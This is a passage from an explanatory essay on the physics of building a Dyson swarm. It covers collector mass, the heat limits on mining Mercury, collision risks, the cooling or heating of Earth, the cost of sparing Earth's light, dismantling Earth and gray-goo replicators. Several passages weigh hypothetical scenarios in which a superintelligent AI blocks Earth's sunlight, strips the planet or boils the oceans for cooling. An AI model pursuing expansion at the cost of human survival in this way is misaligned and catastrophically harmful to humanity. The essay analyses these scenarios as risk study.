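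Sandberg said in the online discussion that he had come to favour designs like these, with light foils, some of which could hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. The largest asteroids would provide enough material for such foils, so Mercury would not have to be dismantled.

But a sail doesn't have to generate or transmit power. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) argues, by analogy with today's solar panels, that collectors probably couldn't be thinner than a few millimetres. Three millimetres of silicon weigh 7 kilograms per square metre, so a full swarm of that thickness would use almost 90 percent of Mercury's mass. The thickness estimate seems too pessimistic, since most of a panel's thickness is glass and other protection, and the silicon is less than a fifth of a millimetre thick. Mirrors that focus light on small generators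 can be thinner still.

The stronger sunlight near Mercury might reduce the mass of Forethought's lightest solar array and radiator from 11 kilograms per kilowatt to a little under 2. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would have to weigh 1.3 kilograms per kilowatt, which doesn't seem far-fetched. The thin collectors would have to weigh only 8 grams per kilowatt, about 200 times less than the best current designs. They could save weight by doing without separate radiators, since a flat black foil at Mercury's distance would stay at around 260 °C by radiating from both sides, but most solar cells work poorly at that temperature.

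The top few kilometres of Mercury's crust would provide enough mass for the thin swarm but contain little iron. If the builder used only magnesium and aluminium, which make up about 17 percent of the crust, the swarm would require six times its weight in rock. Refining in orbit would mean lifting all of that rock, extending the four years at 2,000 K to 25. Refining on the ground would avoid the extra lifting but release more heat there. Collectors made partly of glass or silicon would use more of the rock, so less of it would be needed.

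Thin collectors also speed up the early growth, because each one takes 12 minutes to collect as much energy as its launch used. Without the heat limit, the builder could launch the whole thin swarm in less than four years. With the limit, and one joule of heat per joule of lift, the swarm would be working after about eight years at 2,000 K. At 1,000 K, with antennas and mass drivers that are 90 percent efficient, it would take about 20 years. All these times start when the first square kilometre of panels is running on Mercury, and they assume that processing takes a year and that the machines can multiply fast enough.

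Launching probes alone may not require thin collectors. A swarm of Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors that catches 1 percent of the Sun's light would use 1 percent of Mercury, including the waste rock. If lifting the material produces one joule of heat per joule of lift, the heat limit allows this in 14 years at 2,000 K. At 1,000 K, it would take about 50 years even with the more efficient equipment.

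### Smith's Mars design

In a study he wrote as an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, Jack Smith chose Mars instead of Mercury. Entering orbit around Mercury after a direct flight from Earth takes a change in speed of 12.6 kilometres per second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. Mars is also cooler, and its crust contains 14 percent iron. Smith proposes 5.5 billion satellites in orbit around Mars, each with a mirror 20 metres across and a mass of about 290 kilograms. They would reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground, which would beam electricity to Earth. He estimates that within 50 years of the start of construction, the system could supply as much power as the world used in 2019.

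The mirrors would catch only two or three parts in a trillion of the Sun's light, so this is a Dyson swarm only in name. The efficiency of 0.74 to 2.77 percent in Smith's abstract is the share of the collected light that reaches Earth as usable power, not a share of the Sun's output as the abstract says. A swarm that stays close to Mars can never catch much more than the sunlight falling on the planet, so the design can't grow into a full swarm.

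It also has errors that affect the comparison with Mercury. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but Smith uses 1.88, which is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. Mirrors there would therefore need about 15 times the area of mirrors at Mercury's distance to collect the same power, not the 23 times he calculates. His satellites also orbit only 55 kilometres above the ground, where even the thin Martian air would bring down such large, light mirrors within minutes, so they would need a much higher orbit.

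Smith's 50-year timeline depends on how the launch system grows. Each electromagnetic launcher fires every five seconds, or 6.3 million times a year, and the builders add one launcher a year. At that rate, launching 5.5 billion satellites takes about 41 years. If the number of launchers doubled every year, it would take ten. Smith's timeline is therefore not evidence that a self-copying industry would be slow. His project is about the size one might expect from people who want electricity, whereas in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan nearly all the power goes back into growth until Mercury is completely dismantled.

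### Crowded orbits and ageing collectors

A full swarm has to avoid destroying itself. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how soon collectors on random orbits would hit each other. For a thick swarm with orbits in every direction, each collector can expect its first collision after roughly

t = t_orb / (2πF),

where t_orb is the time of one orbit and F is the coverage. For a full swarm at Earth's distance, this is about two months. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, it is two weeks. A swarm with 1 percent coverage there would have nearly four years.

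Each crash scatters fragments that are fast enough to wreck other collectors, so the destruction accelerates. Lacki estimates that this chain reaction could grind up a full, randomly arranged swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun in little more than two days.

A sensible builder would coordinate the collectors' orbits rather than choose them at random. *Dust to Dust* (2026) describes concentric circular belts, each with its own narrow range of distances and tilts, which keep the collectors apart. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests using the pressure of sunlight to hold collectors in parallel orbits, stacked like plates, that never cross. This works best for extremely light foils. Sunlight would push on a collector of 24 grams per square metre with only a few percent of the force of the Sun's gravity, shifting its orbit only slightly.

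Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a serious problem, because good orbit designs exist and the collectors have plenty of energy to steer. This is reasonable for a swarm under constant control. If control failed, a well-ordered swarm might last much longer than a random one, and Lacki finds that the planets' gravity could take millions of years to make its orbits cross. The riskiest time may be the end of construction. With a five-year delay, about two thirds of the collectors would arrive in the final year, and the builder would have to steer them into orbits that were already filling up.

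Wear matters less while the swarm is growing, because most collectors are new. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the average working collector would be less than a year old when Mercury disappeared. Smith cites a type of heat engine that ran for more than 14 years without maintenance. Smith also cites silicon panels that lose 0.36 to 0.47 percent of their output a year, or about 5 to 6 percent over 14 years. Panels near Mercury would probably age faster, because sunlight is much stronger there and no air would shield them from solar storms.

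Once the swarm is complete, the builder has to keep replacing its collectors. If collectors last 14 years and recycling them takes five, about a quarter of the material is out of service at any time. With one-year recycling, the share is 7 percent. The old collectors are already in orbit, so recycling them doesn't require lifting more material from Mercury or add to the planet's heat.

To catch nearly all of the Sun's light, the belts have to cover every direction, so some collectors would pass between the Sun and Earth.

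## What would a Dyson swarm do to Earth's sunlight and temperature?

A full swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth in the dark but not necessarily freeze it. The collectors have to get rid of the energy they catch, so much of the energy Earth lost as sunlight would still arrive as infrared radiation. If the swarm were outside Earth's orbit, Earth would keep its sunlight and also receive heat from the collectors.

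### Losing the light

If collectors inside Earth's orbit cover all directions evenly, Earth loses sunlight in proportion to their coverage. A swarm with 10 percent coverage blocks 10 percent of the light, and full coverage would make noon as dark as a moonless night. Photosynthesis falls more slowly than sunlight at first, because many leaves get more light on a sunny day than they can use. Algae in the sea can live down to the depth where about 1 percent of the surface light remains, so at 99 percent coverage they could barely live at the surface.

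People would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen. If all the world's plants, animals and soil carbon decayed, they would use up less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air.

### Where the captured energy goes

A swarm can't store the energy it captures because, as Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, that energy would soon break the structure apart. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, for example, would catch about 2,300 watts per kilogram. If none of that energy escaped, the collectors would vaporise in about an hour.

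Nearly all the energy the swarm uses becomes waste heat that it must radiate. Wright makes an exception for work that leaves the swarm, such as a radio beam. Energy converted into antimatter doesn't warm the radiators either.

The temperature of a full swarm follows from setting the power it radiates equal to the Sun's output:

T = T☉ √(R☉/R),

where T☉ and R☉ are the Sun's surface temperature and radius, and R is the swarm's distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance this gives 633 K (360 °C), and at Earth's distance 394 K. Moving the swarm outwards makes it cooler, but the total power stays the same, as *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) also notes. A lone collector near Mercury would be about 100 degrees cooler. In a full swarm, the heat from each collector's inner face lands on other collectors.

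At 633 K the swarm would not glow visibly. A builder might put it closer to the Sun, since Wright finds that very small, hot swarms generally make the best use of material. A swarm at a twentieth of Earth's distance from the Sun would be about 1,760 K and glow visibly, but it would still give plants less than 1 percent of their normal light.

### How cold would Earth get?

Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, but clouds, snow and seawater reflect very little infrared at the swarm's wavelengths. If the swarm radiated all its energy evenly, Earth would absorb nearly all of the 340 watts per square metre that arrived, compared with 238 now. Balbi and Lingam find the same increase, about 102 watts per square metre, for a planet covered in perfectly black solar panels.

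However, most of the infrared would warm the air instead of the ground. A simple model treats the atmosphere as a single layer that radiates equally up and down. If I is the average infrared arriving, a the share of it that the air absorbs and ε the share of the ground's own infrared that the air absorbs, the surface temperature T satisfies

σT⁴ = I (2 − a)/(2 − ε).

Today's climate implies that ε is about 0.78. If the air absorbs the swarm's infrared as well as it absorbs Earth's, a equals ε and the formula simplifies to σT⁴ = I. The greenhouse effect then disappears, because the air blocks as much incoming heat as outgoing heat. The table uses this assumption for a full swarm at Mercury's distance.

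| What happens to the captured energy | Infrared reaching Earth (W/m²) | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm radiates all of it evenly | 340 | 278 K (5 °C) |
| A third leaves as beams or probes, and the swarm radiates the rest evenly | 227 | 251 K (−22 °C) |
| The swarm steers all its heat away from Earth | 0 | about 35 K (−238 °C) |

The temperature in the top row, 278 K, is only 10 degrees colder than today's. This is also the most natural outcome if the swarm's owner uses the energy for computing or industry in space. The surface would average 265 K if the air absorbed all of the swarm's infrared and 315 K if it absorbed none. About 30 percent of the radiation from a 633 K swarm is at wavelengths that mostly pass through clear air, which would make Earth slightly warmer than 278 K, though clouds would block part of this radiation.

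Infrared from a Dyson swarm would keep Earth well above the temperature of space, which is about 3 K. Some people in online discussions overlook this infrared and predict that Earth would cool towards 3 K. Even an ideal swarm at Mercury's distance that sent away as much work as Wright's limit allows would have to radiate about 5 percent of its energy as heat. If that heat spread evenly, it would keep Earth at about 133 K.

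To make Earth colder than that, the builder would have to direct the swarm's heat away from Earth, which is possible in principle. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* suggests that a civilization might do this to hide its swarm from astronomers. Semiz and Ogur (2015) point out that figures for human energy use leave out the power that keeps Earth near 280 K instead of 3 K. Earth would lose nearly all of that power, but its interior would still supply about 0.09 watts per square metre, enough to stop the cooling at about 35 K. Nitrogen and oxygen are solid at that temperature, so the surface would still be uninhabitable.

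The other prediction is that Earth would average about −60 °C if the swarm radiated two thirds of the Sun's energy as infrared. The simple model gives −22 °C for that case, and even if the air absorbed all the infrared, the average would be −34 °C. An average of −60 °C would fit a swarm that radiated one third of the energy and sent two thirds away.

A partial swarm that permanently blocked 6 to 10 percent of Earth's sunlight could freeze the whole planet, but only if the missing energy didn't come back as heat. If the swarm covered 10 percent and radiated all its heat evenly, the simple model gives only about 1 K of cooling.

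### What infrared does to the air

Sunlight warms the ground, which heats the air above it. That air rises, carrying moisture that evaporated from the surface and later falls as rain. Infrared from a swarm would mostly warm the atmosphere from the top. Warm air on top of cold air is stable, so less air would rise and there would be less evaporation and rain, even if the average temperature hardly changed.

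Snow and ice absorb nearly all the infrared at the swarm's wavelengths, so the feedback that helps ice spread under sunlight would almost disappear. A dark Earth at −22 °C would be covered in ice but still warmer than the frozen Earth that Obase and colleagues simulated, where even the tropics averaged about −33 °C.

Some times of day would still be warmer than others. The swarm would cover a disc about 46 degrees wide in the sky. It would be invisible to the eye, but a person standing outside during the day would feel its heat.

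Even in the mildest case in the table, plants would have no light, most food webs would collapse, and ordinary life on land would not survive. Life around hot vents on the seabed might last longer, though many of the animals there use oxygen produced by photosynthesis.

### How quickly land and sea would cool

Earth would cool fastest if it received neither sunlight nor infrared. An answer to *How long to freeze a planet?*, an online question about an opaque shell at Mercury's orbit, treats Earth as a black body. A black body at 288 K would lose 390 watts per square metre, but Earth's atmosphere now lets only about 238 escape, so Earth would cool more slowly than a black body at first.

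The air holds little heat. Without heat from the ground or sea, losing 238 watts per square metre would cool it by about 2 K a day. Places far from the coast would therefore drop below freezing within weeks.

Seawater holds much more heat, so at the same rate of loss, the top 50 metres of the sea would cool by about 3 K a month and start to freeze in a little over half a year. But cold water would sink and warmer water would rise to replace it, so warm seas might stay ice-free for longer. Once ice formed, it would insulate the water beneath and slow further freezing. The ice would take decades to grow 100 metres thick, and the deep ocean would take tens of thousands of years to freeze to the bottom.

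If two thirds of the energy still arrived as infrared, the sea would start freezing after perhaps a few years. The ice would stop growing when it was around 500 metres thick, because heat from Earth's interior would then balance the heat escaping through the ice, and the water below would still be liquid.

### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

Builders who use solar cells have a reason to work farther from the Sun. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) gives the rule

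η = η_ref [1 − β(T − T_ref)],

where η is the efficiency at temperature T and η_ref is the efficiency at 25 °C (T_ref). For today's commercial panels, β is 0.3 to 0.5 percent per degree. Panels at the 120 °C of a full swarm at Earth's distance would lose between 29 and 48 percent of their output. At Mercury's distance, the rule leaves them no output at all, though other cells or heat engines could still work there.

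*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) studies the trade-off between efficiency, material and the effect on Earth. Peters concludes that only a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit could keep its solar cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue. Even that sphere would warm Earth, so people would need some way to control the planet's temperature.

The most quoted result is that a full sphere would warm Earth by 140 K, but accounts of the paper disagree about where the sphere would be. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* places it outside Earth's orbit, Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?* describes it only as near the orbit, and Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) places it inside the orbit.

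Universe Today is right. Peters's conclusion that life needs a sphere beyond Earth's orbit comes with a warning that such a sphere would still heat the planet, and a simple calculation gives the same answer. Treat Earth as a black body, which absorbs all radiation. Sunlight alone supplies an average of 340 watts per square metre and keeps it at 278 K. A full shell just outside Earth's orbit radiates 1,361 watts per square metre from its inner face, and this reaches Earth from every direction, day and night. The total is 1,701 watts per square metre, five times the original amount. Temperature rises with the fourth root of power, so

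T = 278 K × 5^(1/4) ≈ 416 K,

which is 138 K warmer. An evenly radiating sphere inside Earth's orbit could not do this, because it would replace the sunlight instead of adding to it. The black-body Earth would stay at 278 K.

The inner face radiates so much because its heat can't leave directly. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), an earlier paper by Wright, accounts for this by counting how many times a photon crosses the inside of a sphere. In a completely closed shell, infrared from the inner face hits the shell again or whatever is inside it. All the power must leave through the outer face, so the shell has to be hot enough to radiate the Sun's entire output from there.

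The figure of 140 K is probably an underestimate for the real Earth. The planet would absorb about 1,600 watts per square metre, more than five times what a steamy atmosphere can radiate. This would cause a runaway greenhouse effect, and the oceans would evaporate.

A more distant swarm would heat Earth less, because the same power spreads over a larger sphere. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, where Dyson imagined his shell, a full sphere would send Earth another 340 watts per square metre. Earth's black-body temperature would rise to 331 K, about the threshold for a moist greenhouse. Dyson expected people to live on the shell, so his design did not take Earth's climate into account.

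Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power, or 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of the sphere.

The 3 K limit depends on how the collectors radiate their heat. If they radiated equally from both faces, they would send Earth about 37 watts per square metre, or 30 if the electricity left the swarm, and an Earth modelled as a black body would warm by 6 or 7 K. To keep warming below 3 K, they can send Earth no more than about 15 watts per square metre, so most of the heat must leave through their outer faces. Peters's design, as pv magazine describes it, pairs a grey solar cell with a black outer surface, which would radiate more of the heat outward. Climate feedbacks could still raise 3 K of warming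 to around 7 K if they amplified it as strongly as they amplify warming from carbon dioxide.

This swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass, in a layer a fifth of a millimetre thick. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the same amount of silicon could cover the entire sphere more than six times at that thickness. This is a strong argument for building inside Earth's orbit if the goal is to get power quickly, but a swarm there would block Earth's sunlight.

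### What it would cost to spare Earth

Earth receives only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024) by MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. By that figure, a superintelligence that left a hole in its Dyson swarm for Earth would give up the same share of the Sun's light as someone with $170 billion would give up by spending $77. MIRI uses the comparison to argue that a sacrifice being small doesn't guarantee that anyone will make it.

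The figure is correct for the light that lands on Earth, but a simple hole costs far more because the Sun is not a point. For everyone on Earth's day side to see the whole Sun, the swarm must leave clear a cone that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At distance r from the Sun, the cone has radius

ρ = R☉ − (R☉ − R_E)(r/d),

where R_E is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance ρ is about 429,000 kilometres, and the opening takes up

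ρ²/(4r²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere. This is about 30,000 times Earth's share of the light, since most of the light that passes through the hole misses Earth. In MIRI's comparison, the price rises from $77 to about $2.3 million.

The opening must also follow Earth around the Sun, while the collectors orbit every 88 days. The collectors could let the light through by turning edge-on as they crossed the opening. If their orbits were evenly spread, a collector would have to do this about once every 30 years, for up to six and a half hours at a time.

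A permanent gap all the way around the plane of Earth's orbit would take up ρ/r, or about 0.7 percent of the sphere. It would not require exact timing, but collectors on ordinary orbits could not keep it clear. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so every collector crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per lap or stays in it. The collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing, or be light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them above or below the gap.

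With either kind of opening, the rest of the swarm would still radiate heat toward Earth. A full swarm that radiated evenly would add 340 watts per square metre of infrared to Earth's normal sunlight. The single-layer model gives a surface temperature of 337 K, past the threshold for a moist greenhouse. About 10 percent coverage would be enough for 6 K of warming, and feedbacks would lower the coverage needed. To keep Earth habitable, builders would therefore have to let sunlight reach it and also keep the swarm's infrared away.

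A thin mirror with a hole in the middle could reflect the swarm's infrared away from Earth while letting sunlight through. It could stay about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the side facing the Sun, where a craft can keep pace with Earth using little fuel. To hide the whole swarm from Earth, the mirror would need a radius of about 636,000 kilometres and 10,000 times the area of Earth's disc. That is only 0.003 percent of the area of a full swarm at Mercury's distance. The builder could also turn the swarm's radiators away from Earth, which would need less new material but would complicate the design of many collectors.

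There are ways to supply the light that use fewer resources. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question on an online forum, passes on another commenter's suggestion that an AI kind enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. Mirrors just outside the swarm would not help much, because the beam from each would spread to millions of kilometres across before it reached Earth, and most of its light would miss. Mirrors beside Earth would work better. If the opening in the swarm were a tenth as large, a tenth of the Sun's disc would be visible from Earth, and mirrors with nine times the area of Earth's disc could supply the rest of the light.

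Lamps in orbit could light Earth's plants without an opening in the swarm. The light that plants use carries a little under 40 percent of the energy in sunlight. If the swarm turned a third of the light it catches into electricity, and the lamps turned half of that into light for plants, replacing all of the plant light Earth receives would take about a billionth of the Sun's output.

| Way of lighting Earth | Share of the Sun's light given up | Main requirement |
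|---|---|---|
| Gap all the way around | 7 × 10⁻³ | Collectors that hover, or turn at every crossing |
| Opening that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Collectors that turn at the right time |
| Opening a tenth as large | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Mirrors beside Earth |
| Lamps in orbit | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | About 7 × 10¹⁶ watts of light |

The swarm's heat could be useful if combined with lamps. If an evenly radiating swarm kept the dark Earth at 5 °C, lamps supplying about a third of normal plant light would bring the average back to 15 °C in the single-layer model. Full lighting would raise it to about 32 °C unless the builder blocked some of the infrared. The weather would still differ from today's because much of the heat would arrive from above.

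Feeding only people would take much less power. Eight billion people need about 10¹² watts of food energy. If crops turned 1 percent of the lamps' electricity into food, the lamps would use 10¹⁴ watts, five times the power the world uses now. That much power would not keep wild nature alive. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* cites an estimate of about 50 billion metric tons for the productivity of the world's wild plants, many times what people eat.

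A builder who left a hole could also place more collectors farther out to catch the light that missed Earth. At Earth's distance, this light would cover a disc about 4.4 million kilometres across, and each square metre would get 1/27 of the power it would at Mercury's distance. The extra collectors would therefore need 27 times the area of the hole. They would be worth building only once the inner swarm is full and the builder has material to spare, whereas lamps would avoid most of the loss from the start.

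Lamps, mirrors and openings all need upkeep. If collectors stopped turning or lamps broke, Earth would go dark even though the original builder had meant to spare it. Whether a planner who cared only about expansion would make even this small effort depends mainly on how much time it would take.

### How late the change would come

In a swarm that keeps doubling, most of the shading happens at the very end. It takes about 55 doublings to get from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm at Mercury's distance. The first 48 or so bring coverage to 1 percent, and going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes fewer than seven more. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, where capacity doubles every 7.6 months, Earth would lose its sunlight like this:

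| Sunlight lost | Doublings left | Time until the swarm is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10 | 6.3 years |
| 1 percent | 6.6 | 4.2 years |
| 10 percent | 3.3 | 2.1 years |
| 50 percent | 1 | 7.6 months |

Satellites already measure the variation of about 0.1 percent in the Sun's output over its 11-year cycle, so they could easily detect the loss in the top row. Most people would notice nothing for years after that. But if capacity doubled every nine days, as it would with a one-month processing delay, the swarm would go from 1 percent to full coverage in two months, and the sea might still be free of ice when the last sunlight disappeared.

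The dimming could start before the swarm produces any power. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, nearly all the material is still being processed when Mercury is gone, and unfinished collectors or loose dust could block sunlight. The dimming could also last longer, because Mercury's waste heat may limit how fast material can leave. Coverage would then grow steadily instead of doubling. If lifting a thin swarm from a surface at 1,000 K took 68 years, Earth would lose about 1.5 percent of its original sunlight each year.

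A swarm with 1 percent coverage would leave Earth with 99 percent of its sunlight. If none of the captured energy reached Earth as heat, the planet would cool by about 0.7 K, or nearly 2 K with climate feedbacks. If the swarm radiated its heat evenly, Earth's average temperature would hardly change.

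## Would Earth itself be used as raw material?

Even a builder who left Earth its sunlight might want its rock and metal. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* lists the masses of the rocky planets, the Moon and the asteroids, and Earth makes up half of the total. It would also take the most energy of these bodies to dismantle.

### Cheaper material elsewhere

Permanently lifting a kilogram off a body takes GM/R joules, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the body's mass and radius. The energies and masses below come from *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026). The last column divides each mass by 10²¹ kilograms, the mass of a thin full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, on the generous assumption that all the material is usable.

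| Body | Energy to lift 1 kg free (megajoules) | Mass (kg) | Thin swarms it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | about 0 | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 |
| Moon | 3 | 7 × 10²² | 70 |
| Jupiter's moons | about 3 | 4 × 10²³ | 400 |
| Mercury | 9 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 |
| Mars | 13 | 6 × 10²³ | 600 |
| Venus | 54 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 |
| Earth | 63 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6,000 |

A builder who needed more material than the asteroids and Mercury could supply might turn to Mars or Jupiter's moons, and then to Venus, which has almost as much material as Earth and would take slightly less energy per kilogram to lift into space.

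The energy needed to lift material off Earth may not be much of an obstacle to using it. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors near Mercury would take about ten days to supply the energy for lifting its replacement off Earth, compared with a day and a half for lifting it off Mercury. Either wait would matter little if processing the material takes months or years. The air is a bigger obstacle, because cargo leaving an electromagnetic launcher at 11 kilometres per second would burn up near the ground. The Moon, Mercury and the asteroids have almost no air.

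### Taking the whole planet apart

For a planet of uniform density, the binding energy is

E = 3GM² / (5R),

which for Earth is 2.2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's total output. Earth's dense core makes the true figure about a tenth higher.

As on Mercury, waste heat would make dismantling Earth much slower than the energy supply would allow. If each joule of lifting work releases one joule of heat on the ground and the surface must stay below 2,000 K, the process would take about 15,000 years, or 25,000 years after accounting for the shrinking surface. Both figures assume bare rock. Steam from the oceans would trap much of the heat, so the builder would have to remove the water first.

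The same heat limit also determines how much material a builder can get from a planet each year. Dividing the heat the surface can radiate by the heat released per kilogram gives

rate = 3σT⁴ / (hGρ),

where ρ is the planet's density and h is again the heat released per joule of lift. The radius cancels out. A large planet has more surface to cool it, but each kilogram takes more energy to lift. Earth and Mercury have nearly the same density, so at 2,000 K either could supply about 2.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms a year. The less dense Moon could supply two thirds more. For small asteroids, the limit is so generous that the number of machines would set the pace instead.

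The best argument for using Earth in a hurry is that a builder limited by heat would want to mine many bodies at once, and Earth would add about a fifth to the combined supply from Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon. But that helps only a builder whose design needs far more material than the asteroids hold.

Spinning the planet apart would avoid much of the heat, because most of the energy would go into motion. Dyson proposed this in a 1966 paper. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) describes laying conducting cables around the planet along its lines of latitude and running a current through them to create a magnetic field. Generators in orbit would push against the field, giving up some of their own momentum to make the planet turn faster. Once Earth turned about once every 100 minutes, rock at the equator would be on the verge of flying off into space, and more would follow as the push continued.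 In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon and said the point was only that aliens might have done it.

Freitas puts the energy needed to reach that spin at 4 × 10³⁰ joules. Calculating it from Earth's moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun faster) gives about ten times as much, or a little over a day of the Sun's output. Taking the planet apart completely would still require the full binding energy. The time needed would depend on how much of that energy leaked into the planet as heat. If 1 percent leaked, disassembly would take about 150 years with the planet's surface at 2,000 K and 2,450 years at 1,000 K. The longer time is more realistic because copper cables would melt at just under 1,400 K.

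*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers spinning up a planet by pushing on one side of it with light. With the Sun's entire output, Mercury's equator would reach escape speed in 11 years, and the same calculation gives about 670 years for Earth. The post also suggests blasting rock off the surface with antimatter. No machines would have to stay on the ground, so the surface could get much hotter than 2,000 K and cool faster between blasts.

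All of the fast methods of dismantling the whole Earth require a large share of the Sun's output, so the builder would already need a nearly complete swarm to use them. Dismantling the planet therefore can't help build the first swarm faster.

### Using only the surface

Mining Earth could make it uninhabitable long before the planet was used up. A thin swarm needs less than 0.02 percent of Earth's mass, but taking that much from the continents would remove the top 2.5 kilometres of all the land.

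Launching Earth's material slowly enough to protect the climate would be useless to a builder in a hurry. By the simple formula, keeping the warming below 6 K limits waste heat to about 10¹⁶ watts. If each joule of lift released one joule of heat, the builder could launch 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a year and would need about 200,000 years for a thin swarm. With Earth's surface at 2,000 K, it would take a little over four years once the water was gone.

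### Machines that eat the biosphere

Very small replicators might consume Earth's living things instead of its rock, a scenario popularly called "gray goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculates how fast this could happen, assuming the machines are made mostly of diamond-like carbon. Living matter is about 23 percent carbon, compared with 0.03 percent for Earth's crust, and it releases energy when it burns. Most rock is a poor fuel because it has already reacted with oxygen.

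The replication speed comes from a design by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology. It is a microscopic arm that puts a million molecules in place every second. Freitas estimates that a replicator with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Without any limits on growth, its descendants would weigh

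M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

after time t, where M₀ is the mass of the first replicator and τ is 100 seconds. They would use up all the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would need more than three weeks to carry them around the world from one starting point, but releasing them at a million sites would cut this to less than an hour.

Heat is a much stricter limit. Freitas expects the machines to release about 100 megajoules per kilogram they build. In theory, nearly reversible chemistry could reduce this to 0.1 megajoules, but nobody knows how to design such machines. The table shows how long the final doubling must take to keep Earth's average temperature at or below a given level. Freitas's simple model starts from 281 K (8 °C).

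| Highest average temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C, 4 degrees of warming) | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

At temperatures much higher than in the last row, the machines would burn the biomass they feed on. Even at 300 K, the less efficient machines would have to slow down once they together weighed 50 million tons, having converted only 0.001 percent of the biosphere.

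Freitas concludes that fast replicators would release enough heat to be detected, and that replicators causing only 4 °C of warming would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere, long enough for people to mount a defence. Slower ones might escape heat sensors, but they would have to destroy between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere a year to outpace regrowth. People could find them by sampling soil, water and air.

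Global temperature would probably give a weaker warning than this. Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, but the times in the table assume a total of 5 × 10²³. The machines would have to get the rest from sunlight or leave part of the biosphere unconverted, as Freitas partly acknowledges. Releasing 10²³ joules into the top 50 metres of the sea would warm the water by less than 1.5 K. Satellites that look for local hot spots, which Freitas also recommends, would therefore give a better warning than the average temperature. Burning the biosphere also could not boil the oceans, which would take about 40,000 times as much energy.

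Freitas also describes solar-powered dust that makes copies of itself from the gases in air. Starting from one particle, it could block all sunlight in two days, and sunlight would go from 1 percent dimmer to completely blocked in only three and a half hours. Defenders would have little time to respond unless they detected the dust itself well before the sky dimmed.

Replicators that ate rock would depend on sunlight for energy. If they covered all the land, they would take about 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre and, at that rate, 260,000 years to reach a depth of one kilometre. They could destroy life on land, but they would be far too slow to supply a swarm.

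In a mailing-list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had often lacked them, but had several concerns. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Freitas's conclusion that defences are feasible but would take significant effort to develop. Freitas's analysis of deliberate attacks assumes that defenders have equally good technology and prepare in advance, so it gives little reassurance if the planner releasing the machines also controls the defences or is far ahead of everyone else.

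Nobody has built anything close to these machines. They would need to assemble diamond-like structures atom by atom, work reliably without outside help and digest everything from wood to bacteria. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, but each kind can eat only certain foods. Freitas thinks a machine that could eat the whole biosphere would be hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident. It is unclear how hard designing one would be for advanced AI. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) points out that people have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard it is to develop particular technologies, including nanotechnology and Dyson spheres.

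### Why Earth's material is useful early

Ordinary industry has a more immediate use for Earth's surface. Its first machines can use local material without launching anything, and existing factories, cities and scrapyards are full of refined metal. Earth also has unusually rich ores because hot water moving through rock has concentrated metals such as copper. Miners can dig ore with roughly a hundred times as much copper as average crust. The Moon is too dry for its metals to have been concentrated this way.

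Air and water are useful as coolants. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of superintelligence, defends a fictional ending in which an AI boils the oceans for cooling. It calls the ending a best guess at what is physically possible but says the exact technologies are speculative.

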